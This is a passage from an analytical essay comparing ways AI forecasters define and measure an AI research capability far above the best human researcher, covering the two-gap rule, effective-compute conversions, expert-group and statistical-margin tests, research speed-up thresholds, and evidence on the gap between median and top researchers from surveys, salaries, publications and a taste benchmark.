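The middle row matches the published forecast, apart from the rounding of 264 to 250. Its figure of 3.5 months agrees with the median of 0.3 years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

The number of gaps required has a large effect on the progress multiplier and the years humans alone would need, but much less on the actual time. Going from one gap to three means nearly five times as much research but takes only a little over twice as long. The third gap alone would take humans 17 years, but by then AI would be speeding up research hundreds of times, so it would take little more than a month. That is negligible compared with the 80% range for the whole step, which runs from two weeks to 56 years.

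The number of gaps matters more if research is harder than they expected. If going from a median to a top researcher took 10 years instead of 5, advancing one, two or three gaps would take 20, 60 or 140 years of human research. With the same progress multipliers, the actual times would be about 6, 11 and 18 months.

### A label or an input

Using a multiple without stating a reason for it does little harm if the multiple only labels a point on a path that would be the same anyway, but more if it helps determine the path.

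In the December model, the two-gap rule is little more than a label. The model simulates how AI's research ability changes over time, and AI Futures dates the SIAR to when the AI passes two gaps above the top researcher. If the rule required three gaps, the SIAR would need about 51 times the top researcher's taste instead of 13.7 times, and its date would be later. But the simulated AI's ability on any given day would not change, and neither would the dates for the automated coder and the SAR.

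The size of the gap, by contrast, helps determine how fast the simulated AI improves. In the interview, Lifland explained that progress can speed up through better taste alone only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. How fast taste improves depends directly on the ratio of top to median taste. With Lifland's median settings in December, including a ratio of 3.7, taste improved too slowly, and each doubling of research speed would have taken about 20% longer than the one before. The settings imply that a ratio of 4 would reduce this to about 15%. At a ratio of roughly 5.3, with everything else unchanged, the doublings would stop getting longer, and above that they would get shorter. A modest change in the answer to one survey question could therefore determine whether the simulated takeoff slows down or speeds up.

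In the April forecast, the multiple was partly an input. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the progress multiplier and the amount of research at each milestone and filled in the values between them, rather than simulating a continuous path. The multiple determined both numbers for the SIAR, so it also affected the estimated speed of research on the way there. It affected ASI too, because they measured the distance to ASI in steps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR, and a different multiple would have changed the length of each step. They could have corrected for this by re-estimating the number of steps, but the forecast doesn't do so automatically.

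Even if "SIAR" is only a label, its definition can matter to people who plan around its date. In the April forecast, extra gaps added little time because each doubling of research speed took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December model, if computing power doesn't grow, each gap takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so a SIAR defined by three gaps could arrive much later than one defined by two. Extra chips would shorten the wait, and in 38% of the December simulations the doublings got shorter even without them. Lifland agreed with the interviewer that it might take a while to get from matching the top experts to being far better than them, especially without a very fast software-driven takeoff. In that case, how close superintelligence seems depends partly on the choice to double the gap, which nobody has explained.

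## Other ways to measure distance above the best researcher

Forecasters can describe an AI beyond the best human researcher without counting gaps between median and top researchers. Some measure the resources that went into the AI, some compare it with large groups of experts, and some look only at how much it speeds up research. One forecaster has built a model with no milestone above the best human.

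### Years of progress as a unit

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought measure AI progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. They estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so one OOM is about one year of progress at the recent pace. A company whose effective compute grew a thousandfold in four months would have made about three years of progress.

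This unit is appealing because people have already lived through several of these years. Davidson and Houlden point out that three years passed between GPT-2, an early language model, and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Anyone who used those systems has a rough idea of how much progress three years represents.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts from an AI that can do all of a company's research. The company could replace each researcher with 30 copies of the AI, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. The AI only has to match the average researcher, so it ranks below a SAR. If the number of chips stays constant, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

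Past data enters mainly through r, the return on research effort. Epoch AI's figures on computer vision, which compare growth in the number of researchers with the fall in training costs, give an r of about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden doubled this because better algorithms make AI smarter as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to include improvements that companies make after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger computers for finding new ideas, and to 1.2 because returns to research tend to get worse. The final figure is close to the measured one only because the large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel.

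There is even less data on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Forethought's paper estimates at 6 to 16 OOMs above the starting point. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why better training data might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, but not 3 million times. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess, and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed. He also argued that earlier forecasts, including AI 2027's, had no more evidence behind them.

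### Converting the gap into OOMs

Effective compute measures what goes into an AI, so estimating its research ability requires a conversion. Davidson and Houlden borrow one from Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he described as more speculative than most of his work. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals (for example, 50th best instead of 1,000th). To extend the ranking beyond the best human, he imagines choosing the best person from several Earths, much as the December definition does.

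Davidson and Houlden assume that the median researcher at a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. Moving from there to first place improves rank by a factor of 1,000, or three factors of ten. One order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute improves rank by a factor of 20, or 1.3 factors of ten, so the top-to-median gap is about 2.3 OOMs of effective compute (3 / 1.3).

A SIAR is therefore two gaps, or about 4.6 OOMs, above a SAR, which equals four to five years of progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden get about 6 OOMs, measuring from a starting point they place a further factor of 100 in rank below the top researcher. They estimate that AI 2027's median scenario covers this distance in about eight months, and in their own model the chance of covering it faster is roughly 20%. Six OOMs is also the low end of their range for how far software can improve before reaching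 its limits, so in their most pessimistic case a SIAR would be about as good as an AI could get without more chips.

The conversion is sensitive to the guess that the median researcher is the 1,000th best in the world. A SIAR would be 3.1 OOMs above the top researcher if the median researcher were 100th best, and 6.1 OOMs above if they were 10,000th best.

Greenblatt prefers to measure in SDs above the human range, and estimates about 1.2 SDs per OOM of effective compute. GPT-4 did roughly 1 SD better than GPT-3.5 on exams written for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models also improved by about 1 SD each on programming contests. Redwood Research puts the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about 3 SDs, measured across a field of 2 million people. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, that gap is 2.5 OOMs, so a SIAR, two such gaps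 above the top researcher, is 5 OOMs above. This is close to the 4.6 from the ranking method, but Greenblatt chose both conversion rates, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

### The dispute over 2.5 and 6.25

Davidson later tried to work out how much each tenfold increase in effective compute would speed up research by making AI researchers smarter. A reader had suggested that most progress would come from smarter AIs rather than from more copies, and Davidson wanted to know what his model assumed. Its median settings implied that each tenfold increase would make research about 4 times as fast.

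He then checked this against the AI 2027 survey. The survey's speed-up from median to top researchers, spread over the 2.3 OOMs from Greenblatt's conversion, works out to about 2.2 times per OOM.

Davidson's original answer was 1.5, because he used the survey's figure of 2.5 instead of 6.25. The 2.5 is Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment for a real company, whose staff already has a mixture of abilities.

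Another commenter pointed out that the larger figure was right, and Davidson corrected his calculation. The commenter's argument is convincing because the AIs in the workforce are identical, so when a company upgrades its AI from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's, every copy improves by the whole gap.

The correction changes how much each OOM speeds up research, but not the number of OOMs in a gap, which comes from the ranking. At 2.2 times per OOM, the 4.6 OOMs from SAR to SIAR would make research 39 times as fast (6.25 squared). With the survey's figure for taste alone, 3.25, each OOM would make research only 1.7 times as fast.

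If Davidson's original 4 times per OOM were right, an AI would need only 2.6 OOMs to gain the same factor of 39. The two estimates differ by 2 OOMs, or a hundredfold in effective compute. Davidson thought this suggested he might have given too much weight to smarter AIs, but he wasn't fully convinced by 2.2 either. Combined with his other assumptions, 2.2 implied that training an AI with twice the effective compute would help less than running twice as many copies of the old one, which seemed wrong to him. Part of the difference comes from Greenblatt's assumption that some of each OOM goes to speed and extra copies. If a company used all of it for quality, the figure would be higher than 2.2.

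OOMs can measure past progress without reference to people's abilities, but converting them into research skill still requires both the human ranking and the survey. Davidson also assumes that each step up in ability keeps adding the same proportional speed-up beyond the human range. Forethought acknowledges that the model also simplifies by reducing everything an AI can do in research to a single number. Kokotajlo and Lifland's complaint that efficiency trends understate gains in capability applies to OOMs too.

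Greenblatt suggests avoiding the survey by waiting to see how long AIs take to go from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's. If they take two years at the ordinary rate of progress, the gap equals two years of progress, and a SIAR is two gaps, or four years, above the top researcher. The measurement also has to account for any speed-up from AI. If AIs cross the gap in one year while progress is three times as fast as normal, the gap equals three years of ordinary progress, and a SIAR is six years above the top researcher. This is probably the best way to measure the gap, but it gives an answer only once AIs have matched the best researchers.

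### Outperforming whole groups of experts

Some definitions of superintelligence compare an AI with groups instead of individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

They chose groups because a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working together, which makes it hard to say what counts as one AI and whom to compare it with. A comparison with groups needs only one requirement, for what the whole system achieves, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland had to set separate requirements for quality, speed and number of copies.

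Genewein and colleagues give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. They fix the technology at 2010 because better tools and textbooks make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it.

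Nobody can assemble such a group and keep it at work for ten years, so any comparison would have to rely on judgement. The 2010 date is also a problem for AI research, because experts restricted to chips from that year could train only tiny models by today's standards. An AI with modern chips could beat them without being a better researcher.

A group test also can't distinguish many good researchers from a few extraordinary ones. AI 2027's fictional company could run 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed. If they were SARs, each would match the company's top researcher, and they could do ten years of thinking in four months. If waiting for experiments didn't slow them down, they might meet the group standard for AI research with no more skill than the best human. The SIAR definition is meant to describe AI with more skill than that.

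Genewein and colleagues also considered a higher standard, under which an AI is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. Applying it means checking whether adding humans still improves the results, without having to measure how good the humans are. They rejected this standard partly because it could lead people to conclude that humans would be obsolete, when an AI would still need people to decide which results are worth having.

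The Legg-Hutter score, which underlies these informal definitions, doesn't use humans as a reference. It is an AI's average performance over every task that a computer could represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. The scale extends far above the human range, up to a theoretical ideal agent. But no computer can run that agent, and Genewein and colleagues use the score only to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. A forecaster can't use it to estimate how many years separate a SAR from a SIAR.

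### Beating experts by a statistical margin

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a test that evaluators could carry out. They sort tasks into families, have an AI and a team of experts do the same tasks under the same conditions, and score each result between 0 and 1. For each family, they then calculate a margin:

margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

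Here n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the AI's score and the experts' score. To count as a superintelligence, an AI must have a margin of at least some threshold, such as 2, in every family. It must also pass other tests, including tests of cost, coordination and how well it keeps improving itself.

The test has the advantage that evaluators publish the threshold in advance and don't need to assume any curve for human ability or imagine other Earths. However, the margin measures how confident they can be that the AI is better, not how much better it is.

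Suppose an AI averages 0.72 and the experts average 0.70, with an s of 0.2. On 25 tasks the margin is 0.5 and the AI fails, but on 400 tasks the same lead gives a margin of 2 and the AI passes. The margin grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so an evaluator could pass almost any AI that is slightly better than the experts by adding enough tasks.

Dividing by s alone would remove this effect and give a lead of 0.1 SDs in both cases. The unit would still differ from the one in the December definition, because s measures variation in results between tasks, while AI Futures' SDs measure variation in ability between people.

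The scores also stop at 1, so if the experts average 0.95, no AI can lead them by more than 0.05. A SAR and a SIAR might both score close to 1, and evaluators would need much harder tasks to separate them. Chojecki offers a reasonable way to show that an AI has passed the experts, but a poor way to show that it is two gaps beyond them.

### Measuring the effect on research

Forecasters can also measure an AI's effect on research instead of its ability. Anthropic does this in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new AI models. The cards include a threshold of a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

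A threshold like this compares how fast Anthropic's AI is improving with how fast it would have improved without AI's help. Anthropic has to estimate both speeds, but it doesn't have to place the AI on a scale of research skill, so the threshold works even if the AI doesn't resemble any human researcher.

The progress multiplier in the April forecast is a measure of the same kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland could have defined a SIAR as any AI with a multiplier of 250, without mentioning the human gap. Davidson and Houlden partly do this. Their AI would have different strengths and weaknesses from a person, so they count it as matching their definition if it speeds up progress as much as 30 fast copies of every researcher would. Redwood Research also uses an effect to define full automation, which a company has reached if removing all but five or ten of its human researchers would slow progress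 by less than 5%.

Measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research requires estimating how fast the company would have worked without AI. That estimate becomes less certain as AI does more of the work and people lose the habit of working without it. The speedup also depends on the company, since the same AI would speed up research less where chips were scarce.

Very different AIs can also produce the same speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast without being any better than people at choosing experiments. Davidson and Houlden estimated that automating all research would make it 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. An AI that doubles the speed of software progress might therefore be one that only helps with coding or, at the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, one that has replaced every researcher.

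Anthropic's September 2026 index instead measures the share of the company's research work that AI leads. This also needs no scale of ability, since someone only has to judge who led each piece of work. But an AI that led all the research would score 100% whether it was a SAR or a SIAR, so the index is useful mainly until AI reaches human level.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has proposed comparing how much humans and AI agents can achieve with the same budget (METR 2026). AI may be better value for small budgets and humans for large ones. The budget at which humans become better value is the AI's "expenditure horizon". METR illustrated this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated, very roughly, that each 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour at the margin.

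This avoids some of the problems with multipliers because it includes the cost of chips and AI use as well as people's time. It also measures both ordinary research and AI research in dollars. But once AI is better value at every budget, the two cost curves never cross, so there is no horizon to report. A SAR might already be at that point, depending on how much it costs to run, and a SIAR would be beyond it.

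### Leaving the milestone out

A forecaster may decide that no milestone above the human level is worth the added complexity. Thomas Kwa took this view in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026. He based his model on AI Futures' December model but cut the parameters from 33 to 8. He thought the larger model was too sensitive to one assumption about how quickly the length of tasks AI can do will grow, which alone could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

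Kwa's model tracks the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, f. People then work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour is spread over a smaller area:

growth of software = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the software. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power matter, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The share of tasks automated, f, rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% as S and C grow, but never reaches it. Automating half the tasks doubles the effective amount of human labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

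Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of the work by January 2026. His median forecast is that automation will pass 99% in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 because of automation and growth in chips and staff. He concludes that AI could become extremely powerful without any leap in research taste, which makes a SIAR less essential to the overall picture than AI 2027 suggests.

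However, the model covers only the period up to about SAR. Kwa treats the early stages of research taste as part of the planning that goes into coding, and ignores the later stages. He says his model therefore predicts when AI will automate research, not how fast AI will improve afterwards, and that progress could be faster than he forecasts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

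His own numbers imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. With the number of chips and people fixed, automating 99% of tasks would make software progress only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast, because research would still be short of computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland's SAR has a multiplier of 25 and their SIAR one of 250. Even with α at 0.35, METR's model would need 7 million times as much effective labour to reach 250. It has no term for research taste, which is supposed to make up the difference.

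### The measures compared

| Measure | Unit | What someone has to measure | Does it work above the human range? | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-gap rule | Top-to-median gaps | How far apart the median and top researchers are | Yes, if the human scale continues | How the choice of company and curve affects the target |
| Forethought's effective compute | OOMs, or years of recent progress | Growth in training compute and software efficiency | Yes, for inputs; skill needs a conversion from human data | What the AI can do, and which abilities have improved |
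| Genewein and colleagues' expert groups | Performance against a large group | What tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years | Yes, but without a distance above the group | Whether the AI wins by skill or by numbers |
| Chojecki's margin | Standard errors | AI and expert scores on the same tasks | Only until scores approach 1 | The size of the lead, since more tasks increase the margin |
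| Anthropic's doubling threshold | Ratio of two speeds | Progress with AI and an estimate of progress without it | Speed ratios do, but this threshold is far below SIAR | Whether the speed-up comes from coding, extra copies or better taste |
| Anthropic's index | Share of research work | Who led each piece of work | No, it stops at 100% | How good the work is and how much faster it goes |
| METR's expenditure horizon | Dollars | What humans and AI achieve at each budget | No, once AI is better value at every budget | How far ahead AI is after that |
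| METR's simpler model | Fraction of tasks automated | How much work AI does now and how fast that share grows | No, it approaches 100% | Any gain from research taste better than a human's |

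## How large the gap between median and top researchers is

A forecaster using the two-gap rule needs to estimate how much better a company's top researcher is than its median one. Current estimates come from two small surveys and the forecasters' own judgement. Pay, publication records and a new test of research taste provide further evidence, though none measures exactly the gap in the definition.

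### Eight answers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go at an imaginary company where everyone was as good as the best person at the friend's own company than at one where everyone was as good as the median person there. Before seeing the answers, the forecasters guessed 4 times faster. The median answer was 6.25 times for research as a whole and 3.25 times for research taste alone.

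If taste and the other skills, mainly engineering, combine by multiplication, the other skills would account for a factor of about 1.9, and taste would make up nearly two thirds of the gap on a log scale. These figures are approximate, because dividing one median by another may give a number that none of the eight believed.

Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the median. The median of eight is midway between the fourth and fifth answers, so 6.25 could come from answers of 5 and 7.5. Even if the eight respondents were a random sample of staff at leading companies, a confidence interval of about 93% for the median among all staff would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. They weren't a random sample, and friends of AI forecasters may well think about research much as the forecasters do.

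Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% range of 1.25 to 5 for the factor of 2.5, which they derived from the survey by taking a square root. If all of that uncertainty came from the survey answer, the range for the gap would be about 1.6 to 25. Squaring those figures gives a SIAR worth from 2.4 to 625 top researchers, and a SIAR at the low end would hardly be superintelligent.

People also tend to misjudge productivity. AI Futures cite a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. In a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) expected answers about speed to overstate gains in value, since a researcher can use AI to quickly build an impressive dashboard that matters little to the project. The eight friends also answered a question about speed, but their answers could understate value instead. Good taste often means choosing a better project rather than finishing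 one sooner, and people asked about "faster" may not give enough credit for that.

### A company is not a person

The friends compared whole companies, but the definition ranks individual people. The gap between companies can differ a great deal from the gap between individuals, partly because researchers share ideas and chips.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all learn from the same two. A company staffed entirely by superstars would learn 1.5 times as much as one staffed entirely by very good researchers, but the second company could get the same gain by hiring one superstar. In this example, the answer to the survey question would be 1.5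 however large the company was, and it would be a poor measure of what one superstar is worth to an employer.

Scarce computing power causes a different problem. The definition leaves out the delays it causes, but Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the survey's result as a speed-up with a fixed compute budget, which already includes them. On their guess about how much a shortage of chips slows researchers down, a staff that thought ten times as fast would make research go only 4 times as fast, and the 6.25-fold gap in progress would correspond to a staff that thought about 21 times as fast.

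The forecasters suspect that the choice between progress and labour makes little difference, and they are right about where a SIAR falls on the scale. Switching from progress to labour stretches every distance on the log scale in the same proportion, so an AI two gaps above the top researcher stays two gaps above. However, the same AI would be worth 39 top researchers when measured by progress and more than 400 when measured by labour.

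Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, because a real company already has researchers of mixed ability. Their summary table calls this "halving", which would literally give 3.1, but a footnote confirms that they used the square root.

The forecasters don't explain why a real company should be exactly halfway between all-median and all-best on a log scale. If research ability is lognormal, and the top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median and 6.25 times as good, the average researcher is only 1.2 times as good as the median. Replacing everyone with the best would then make research 5.2 times as fast, about twice the forecasters' figure of 2.5. For 2.5 to be right, the best people must already count for far more than their share of the staff. That is plausible, since they decide what other people work on and probably get more of the chips.

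The December model reportedly makes the opposite assumption, that a company's taste is the plain average of its researchers' taste. With a top-to-median ratio of 3.7, that average is about 1.1 times the median. Replacing the real staff with top researchers then improves taste 3.4 times, whereas the square-root rule in the other version of the forecast would give 1.9 times for the same gap. A researcher who discussed the model with its builders objected that the top 0.3% of staff surely contribute more than an average allows, because they set research directions. One of the builders replied that the team had planned to replace the average but ran out of time.

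### Twelve more answers and the figure of 3.7

The forecasters assume that the curve between median and top researchers is lognormal. A single ratio between the two can't show whether it is, but they have since collected twelve answers that test this.

They calculated how much taste rises per SD from the 90th percentile to the top researcher, and divided it by the rise per SD from the median to the top. A lognormal curve gives a ratio of exactly 1. The median respondent's answers gave 1.01 for a company with 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one with 100.

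The test is less demanding than it looks. Suppose a top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median and has 3.7 times the median's taste. On a lognormal curve, every SD multiplies taste by about 1.53, so the researcher at the 90th percentile has 1.7 times the median's taste. If each SD instead added a fixed amount, that researcher would have 2.1 times the median's taste, and each SD from there to the top would multiply taste by only about 1.36 on average. The ratio of 1.36 to 1.53 is 0.89, whereas a lognormal curve would give 1. Comparing the logarithms of these factors, which may be what the forecasters did, gives 0.73. The answers fit the lognormal curve better by either measure, but twelve people guessing about colleagues can't reliably tell 1 from 0.89. The builder who reported the result advised readers to take it with a huge grain of salt.

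The twelve answers also cover only the range of taste that people can observe. They are evidence that taste rises steadily from the 90th percentile to the best person at a company.

The December model's ratio of 3.7 is a little higher than the 3.25 in the first survey. AI Futures say that only some of the model's values are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The 3.7 seems to be part data and part guess. The surveys have twenty answers in total, some perhaps from the same people, so the forecasters' later estimates of 4 to 4.35 are well within the expected error.

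### What salaries can show

Kokotajlo and Lifland also take the enormous pay packages that leading companies give their top researchers as a sign that the best are much better than the rest. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000 a year, a typical researcher at a leading AI company something like $1 million, and a superstar more than $30 million. If pay tracked skill, the gap within a company would be a factor of at least 10, and perhaps 30.

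However, pay can exaggerate differences in skill. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger number of less able people are a poor substitute. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, a margin of about 1%, but got far more than 1% extra attention. In the United States, an actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median driver, because each driver can drive only one truck.

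AI researchers meet both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches every user at once, and ChatGPT alone has almost a billion. A company short of chips can't make up for weaker judgement by hiring more people, because it can't run enough experiments. Epoch AI therefore expect that a researcher who is only twice as good as the median could earn many times as much. Competition between companies raises pay further, as with the $100 million packages Meta reportedly offered to OpenAI researchers. Companies also pay for things other than research skill, such as management ability or knowledge of the results of a rival's expensive experiments.

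The pay gap is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the skill gap than to an estimate of it. Epoch AI similarly conclude that, in an AI takeoff, copying a top researcher may speed up research much less than a hundredfold pay gap would suggest. They also say that they know of no good way to quantify researcher quality, so we can't correct the salary evidence by simply subtracting the superstar effect.

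The superstar effect stretches the top of the pay scale far more than the bottom, so pay would be lopsided even if skill were not. This also weakens Kokotajlo and Lifland's inference from salaries that the weakest researchers are much closer to the median than the best ones are. A better reason to expect that pattern is that companies reject weak applicants.

### What publication records can show

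The physicist William Shockley counted publications by staff at large laboratories, including Los Alamos, and found that they roughly followed a lognormal distribution (*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, 1957). He suggested that writing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. He listed eight, including thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing well and dealing with journal editors. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 25 times as much.

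Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to AI researchers, who need to be good at coordinating chips, engineering and inventing algorithms. If the effects of these skills multiply, pay should follow a lognormal curve too. This is the best theoretical reason for the forecasters' choice of curve. The argument also requires that no single skill dominates, which is less certain for taste alone than for research as a whole.

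O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that the extremes of performance are further out than most people assume. Across 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, they found that a power law fitted about 94% of the samples better than a bell curve did. Under a power law, the best person in a large group can be far better than the median, and each step up the ranking multiplies performance by more than the last. If research skill followed a power law, the top-to-median gap at a big company would be larger than a lognormal curve predicts.

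Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) disputed this in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, arguing that much of the skew comes from how people measure performance. Counts of papers or awards can't go below zero, many samples leave out everyone who was never successful, and some people have more opportunities than others. O'Boyle and Aguinis had also compared only two curves. Aguinis later tested more curves on 229 samples with Joo and Bradley in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017). In about 75% of the samples, the best fit was a curve with an exponential tail, which is less extreme than a power law. The curve for output in general is still unsettled, and the lognormal is a reasonable middle choice.

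Settling the gap in output would not settle the gap in taste, because a list of publications doesn't record the experiments behind them and so can't show how much a researcher learned from each one. Only about three of the eight abilities on Shockley's list resemble taste, namely finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Someone 50% better at just those three would publish 3.4 times as much, compared with 25 times for all eight. The 3.4 is very close to the survey's 3.25 only by coincidence, since Shockley used 50% just as an illustration.

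Publication counts also mix skill with hours, funding, team size, luck and each field's customs about who counts as an author, all of which widen the spread of output but not of taste. Other biases narrow the spread of output. For example, a researcher with excellent taste may drop a weak project after one experiment, when a colleague would have got a paper out of it. The biggest problem here is that leading AI companies keep much of their work secret, so the people the definition ranks are often missing from the records.

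### A test of taste

A more direct approach is to give several people the same research problem and the same chips, then compare what they achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a model on or making a model resist hostile prompts. It scores the results of running the experiments, whereas most earlier tests of research judgement asked people or AIs to rank finished papers, or compared their ideas with papers that later became influential.

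The person or AI being tested describes an experiment to a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes all the code, runs it and reports back. They then choose the next experiment, and continue until they have used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. If one researcher needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and another needs 20, the second has twice the taste. This is close to what AI Futures means by taste, since it measures how much a researcher gets from each unit of computing power and leaves out engineering.

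Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting the tasks, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The taste of the best AI, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times the baseline, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

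If each expert did one task, the baseline is the best of only three people on average, which is typically 0.85 SDs above the median. The best of 1,000 is 3.2 SDs above. A forecaster therefore has to assume a size for the human gap to judge whether Opus 5.5 matches the top researcher on such tasks. If a top researcher 3.1 SDs above the median has 3.7 times the median expert's taste, the baseline has about 1.4 times and Opus 5.5 about 3.3 times, a little short of the top researcher. With the survey's ratio of 3.25, Opus 5.5 and the top researcher would be about level. With 4.35, the highest of the forecasters' recent estimates, Opus 5.5 would have about 3.4 times the median's taste and still be well behind. The test's own error range is wider than these differences.

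This calculation treats the 24 experts as if they were one company's staff, and it ignores luck. Each attempt depends partly on which ideas happen to work, so picking the best attempt partly selects for luck. Measuring the gap between people would require many more experts, each trying several tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every AI six attempts at each task but didn't do the same for people, which is understandable given the cost.

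The gap also depends on the unit. Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate their scoring with a researcher who matches the expert's final score in half the chip time and ends up with a result 1.5 times as good, so the gap is 2 times in computing power and 1.5 times in results. The factor of 2 applies only to running experiments one after another, where the researcher reaches the score in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't imply that the researcher could reach the score in the same time with half as many chips, because a longer run gives more chances to learn from earlier results.

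Finally, the tasks are easy to score and give quick feedback, and the experts didn't choose the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems as part of taste but don't test it. Top researchers may have their largest advantage in choosing problems. If so, even a perfect measurement of the human gap on these tasks would understate the overall gap.

### How headcount and hiring change the ruler

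Even if someone measured precisely how taste varies between people, the gap would still depend on the company, because a larger company is likely to have a better best researcher. If skill, measured in SDs, follows a bell curve, the size of a group determines the expected position of its best person. The December definition puts a SIAR three times as far above the median as that person. The last two columns assume, as the December model reportedly does, that each SD multiplies taste by about 1.53.

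| Researchers at the company | Top researcher, SDs above the median | SIAR, SDs above the median | Top researcher's taste (median = 1) | SIAR's taste (top = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 26 |

If a company grew from 100 researchers to 10,000 without changing its hiring standards, its median researcher would be as good as before, but a SIAR would have to be about five times better than before. Humans as good as the SIAR would also become a few hundred million times rarer with each tenfold increase in staff.

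The December model reportedly avoids this by using the 99.9th percentile for the top researcher, whatever the headcount. The written definition, however, refers to the company's actual top researcher, who could resign. At a company of 1,000, the second-best researcher is expected to be about 2.9 SDs above the median. If the best one left, the taste required of a SIAR would fall from 61 times the median's to 42 times, even though no AI had changed. Using a percentile would make the definition much better and clearer.

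Layoffs can also narrow the gap, by raising the median. Suppose a company's top researcher has 3.7 times the median's taste, and the company dismisses the weaker half of its researchers because AI now does their work. The new median is the old 75th percentile, so the ratio falls to 2.8, and under the April rule a SIAR needs to be worth only 7.7 top researchers instead of 13.7. Kokotajlo and Lifland guarded against layoffs when they defined the number of AI copies and the progress multiplier, but they don't explicitly do the same for the skill ranking. AI Futures improved on this in December by judging the SAR as if it were placed in a present-day company, so later layoffs don't affect the comparison.

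Hiring standards also affect the gap. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a company, their skill is lognormal with a factor of 1.5 per SD, and the company hires the best 1,000. The median employee is then about 1.6 SDs above the median applicant, and the best is about 3.9 SDs above. The gap between them is 2.2 SDs on the applicants' scale, so the top researcher is worth about 2.4 median colleagues. Under the April rule, a SIAR must be worth 6 top researchers.

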